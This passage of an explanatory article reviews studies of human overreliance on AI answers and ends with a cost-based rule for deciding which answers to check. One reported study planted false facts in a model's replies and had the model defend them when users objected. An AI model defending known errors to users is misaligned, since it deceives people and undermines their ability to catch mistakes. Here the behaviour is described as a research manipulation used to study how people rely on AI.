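| No questions first | 61% | 39% | 81 seconds |
| Two questions first | 76% | 52% | 55 seconds |

The questions made people more likely to accept both good and faulty plans. Sensitivity, calculated from these acceptance rates, was nearly the same without the questions (about 0.6) as with them (about 0.7). These figures are approximate, since people could also reject a good plan because they preferred a different one. Ratings of general trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

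People were especially likely to overlook faults in the parts of the plan that they had discussed. They accepted 60% of plans with a fault in one of those parts and 43% of plans with a fault elsewhere. For example, a plan that followed someone's stated preference for installing the lock themselves may have seemed right even though the lock would arrive too late. Zheng and colleagues had considered that discussing a topic might instead make people examine it more closely.

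At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked people whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed it had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who said they had only suspected something was wrong and 92% for those who said they had noticed nothing. People reported this after learning about the faults, so their memories may be inaccurate. But the results suggest why general warnings have so little effect. A warning can make people suspicious, but those who were only vaguely suspicious rarely rejected the faulty paragraph.

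Faults were hard to find even when everything people needed was on the screen. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, which they could see by comparing the plan with the request. Only one found a factual error, which required comparing the plan with its sources.

A button for checking a chatbot's answer might help if people press it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 people false health information from a chatbot, including a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the chatbot more credible when its style was more conversational. Some participants also saw a small warning icon, a button they could press to check the information, or a button they had to press before going on.

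Trust fell only among people who pressed the button to check the information, not among those who just saw the icon. Nearly half of the participants checked when they had the option. Those who did may already have been more doubtful, so it is hard to tell how much the tool itself lowered their trust. Because the chatbot gave only false information, it is also unclear whether checking would have helped people keep believing true information.

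### What people do and what they report

If people who accept errors behave differently from those who catch them, software might detect this and offer help at the right moment. *Behavioral Indicators* looked for such differences in recordings of 77 people's clicks, scrolling and typing. The researchers had planted errors in the model's replies, such as false admission prices for sights in Copenhagen, and told the model to defend them if anyone objected. They then grouped short stretches of activity and compared how much the errors had affected the work of the people in each group.

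Five patterns stood out:

- *Copying.* While planning a trip, people who kept many errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- *Reading the task first.* Some people began by reading the instructions or the article closely. This pattern never appeared in groups with high overreliance.
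- *Going back for each step.* When ranking survival equipment, some people returned to the model's reply before placing each item. More independent users read the reply and then did the ranking themselves.
- *Moving around the page.* People who relied heavily on the model scrolled quickly and pasted long passages, while others went to particular places in the text and made small changes.
- *Hesitating and then accepting.* Some people paused for a long time, asked the model another question, and adopted its answer anyway.

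The last pattern makes sense because the model would generate justifications for its errors. These users had doubts, but they checked them with the same model that had made the mistake.

*Behavioral Indicators* doesn't show that any of these habits caused people to accept errors. The analysis began with 154 groups of activity and found 18 with clearly high or low overreliance, some based on only a handful of people. For the trip and the article summary, it also counted how many planted errors people kept but not how much correct information they threw away, so someone who ignored the model completely would have scored perfectly. A system that interrupted everyone who pasted a paragraph would also interrupt many people pasting correct text.

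Surveys cover more of people's working lives but rely on self-reports. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software professionals in 17 countries for *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*. Most said they would not be comfortable using a model's code in a live product without human review. Yet about half said they often or very often turned to a model before documentation or colleagues, and a clear majority said they often relied on one instead of engaging with coworkers or meetings.

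These answers are compatible, because a programmer may ask a model first and still review what it writes. De Souza Santos and colleagues argue that most of their participants judged the output with appropriate care. The survey can't establish that, because it measured whether people would be comfortable without a review, not how carefully they review or how many faults they find. Asking a model first can be sensible when it usually has the answer, but someone who stops reading documentation may lose an independent way to notice its errors.

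People's reports of how much they checked can differ widely from what they did. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who used the AI said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on their own reading of its linked sources, but recordings show they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles of the links, as one participant described doing. In the study of clarifying questions, 143 of the 180 participants said that in daily life they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI, but participants accepted nearly half of the faulty plans.

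### When is a check worth making?

A simple rule can help people decide which answers to check. Suppose that a check always finds the error if there is one, and that finding it prevents all the harm. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. With a check, the cost is *c*, whether the answer turns out to be right or wrong. Checking therefore pays when

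*p* × *L* > *c*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*.

Suppose that looking up a train time takes one minute and missing the last train would delay the traveller by an hour. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1/60, or about 1.7%. If the next train leaves ten minutes later, a mistake causes only a ten-minute delay and the threshold rises to 10%. The effort of checking and the harm from a mistake don't have to be measured in minutes, but they must be in the same unit, which is difficult when checking takes a moment and a mistake puts someone's health at risk.

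Real checks miss some errors, and one that finds only a share *s* of them is worth doing when *p* × *s* × *L* > *c*. In the experiment with Theta, people who opened a source spent about a minute longer and were right about 13 percentage points more often when Theta was wrong. If opening the source caused all of that difference, it led people to catch about 13 extra errors in every 100. With a check that weak, the traveller who might miss the last train should check only if the chance of error is above about 13%. A check that sometimes makes people reject right answers is worth even less. An official timetable is a much better check because it nearly always settles the question.

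Most people can estimate *c* and *L* roughly. They seldom know *p*, the chance that *this* answer is wrong, and a model's average error rate is a poor substitute. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 95 right. A check takes one minute and always works, and a mistake wastes ten minutes, so checking saves time only when the chance of error is above 10%. A user who knows only the average error rate of 5% will conclude that no answer is worth checking.

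Now suppose the chatbot's error rate is 1% on 80 questions about well-known subjects and 21% on the other 20, which are about obscure ones. The average is still 5%. A user who can tell the two kinds apart will check only the 20 answers about obscure subjects.

| Policy | Time spent checking | Expected cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 minutes | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
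| Check everything | 100 minutes | 0 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Check 20 answers at random | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Check the 20 obscure answers | 20 minutes | 8 minutes | 28 minutes |

Checking 20 answers at random costs more than checking none, but checking the 20 most likely to be wrong nearly halves the total cost. A warning or compulsory delay could therefore leave people worse off if it leads them to check more often without helping them choose what to check.

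The user in the last row only needed to recognise a kind of question that the chatbot often gets wrong, not which individual answers were wrong. Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions told people about such kinds of question. Users can also adjust their estimate of how likely a single answer is to be wrong by looking at contradictions, missing sources and the model's expressions of doubt, if they have independent evidence that these signs go with errors. Without such evidence, a user who asks the model how likely it is to be wrong is still trusting the model's own judgement.

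A precise estimate of the error rate matters less when the stakes are very high or very low. If a mistake in the same example wasted ten hours, the threshold would fall to about 0.17%, below the error rate for either kind of question, and the user should check everything. If a mistake wasted only two minutes, the threshold would be 50% and the user should check nothing. Between those extremes, the right decision depends on the error rate, which users can rarely look up and may have to estimate from answers they have already checked.
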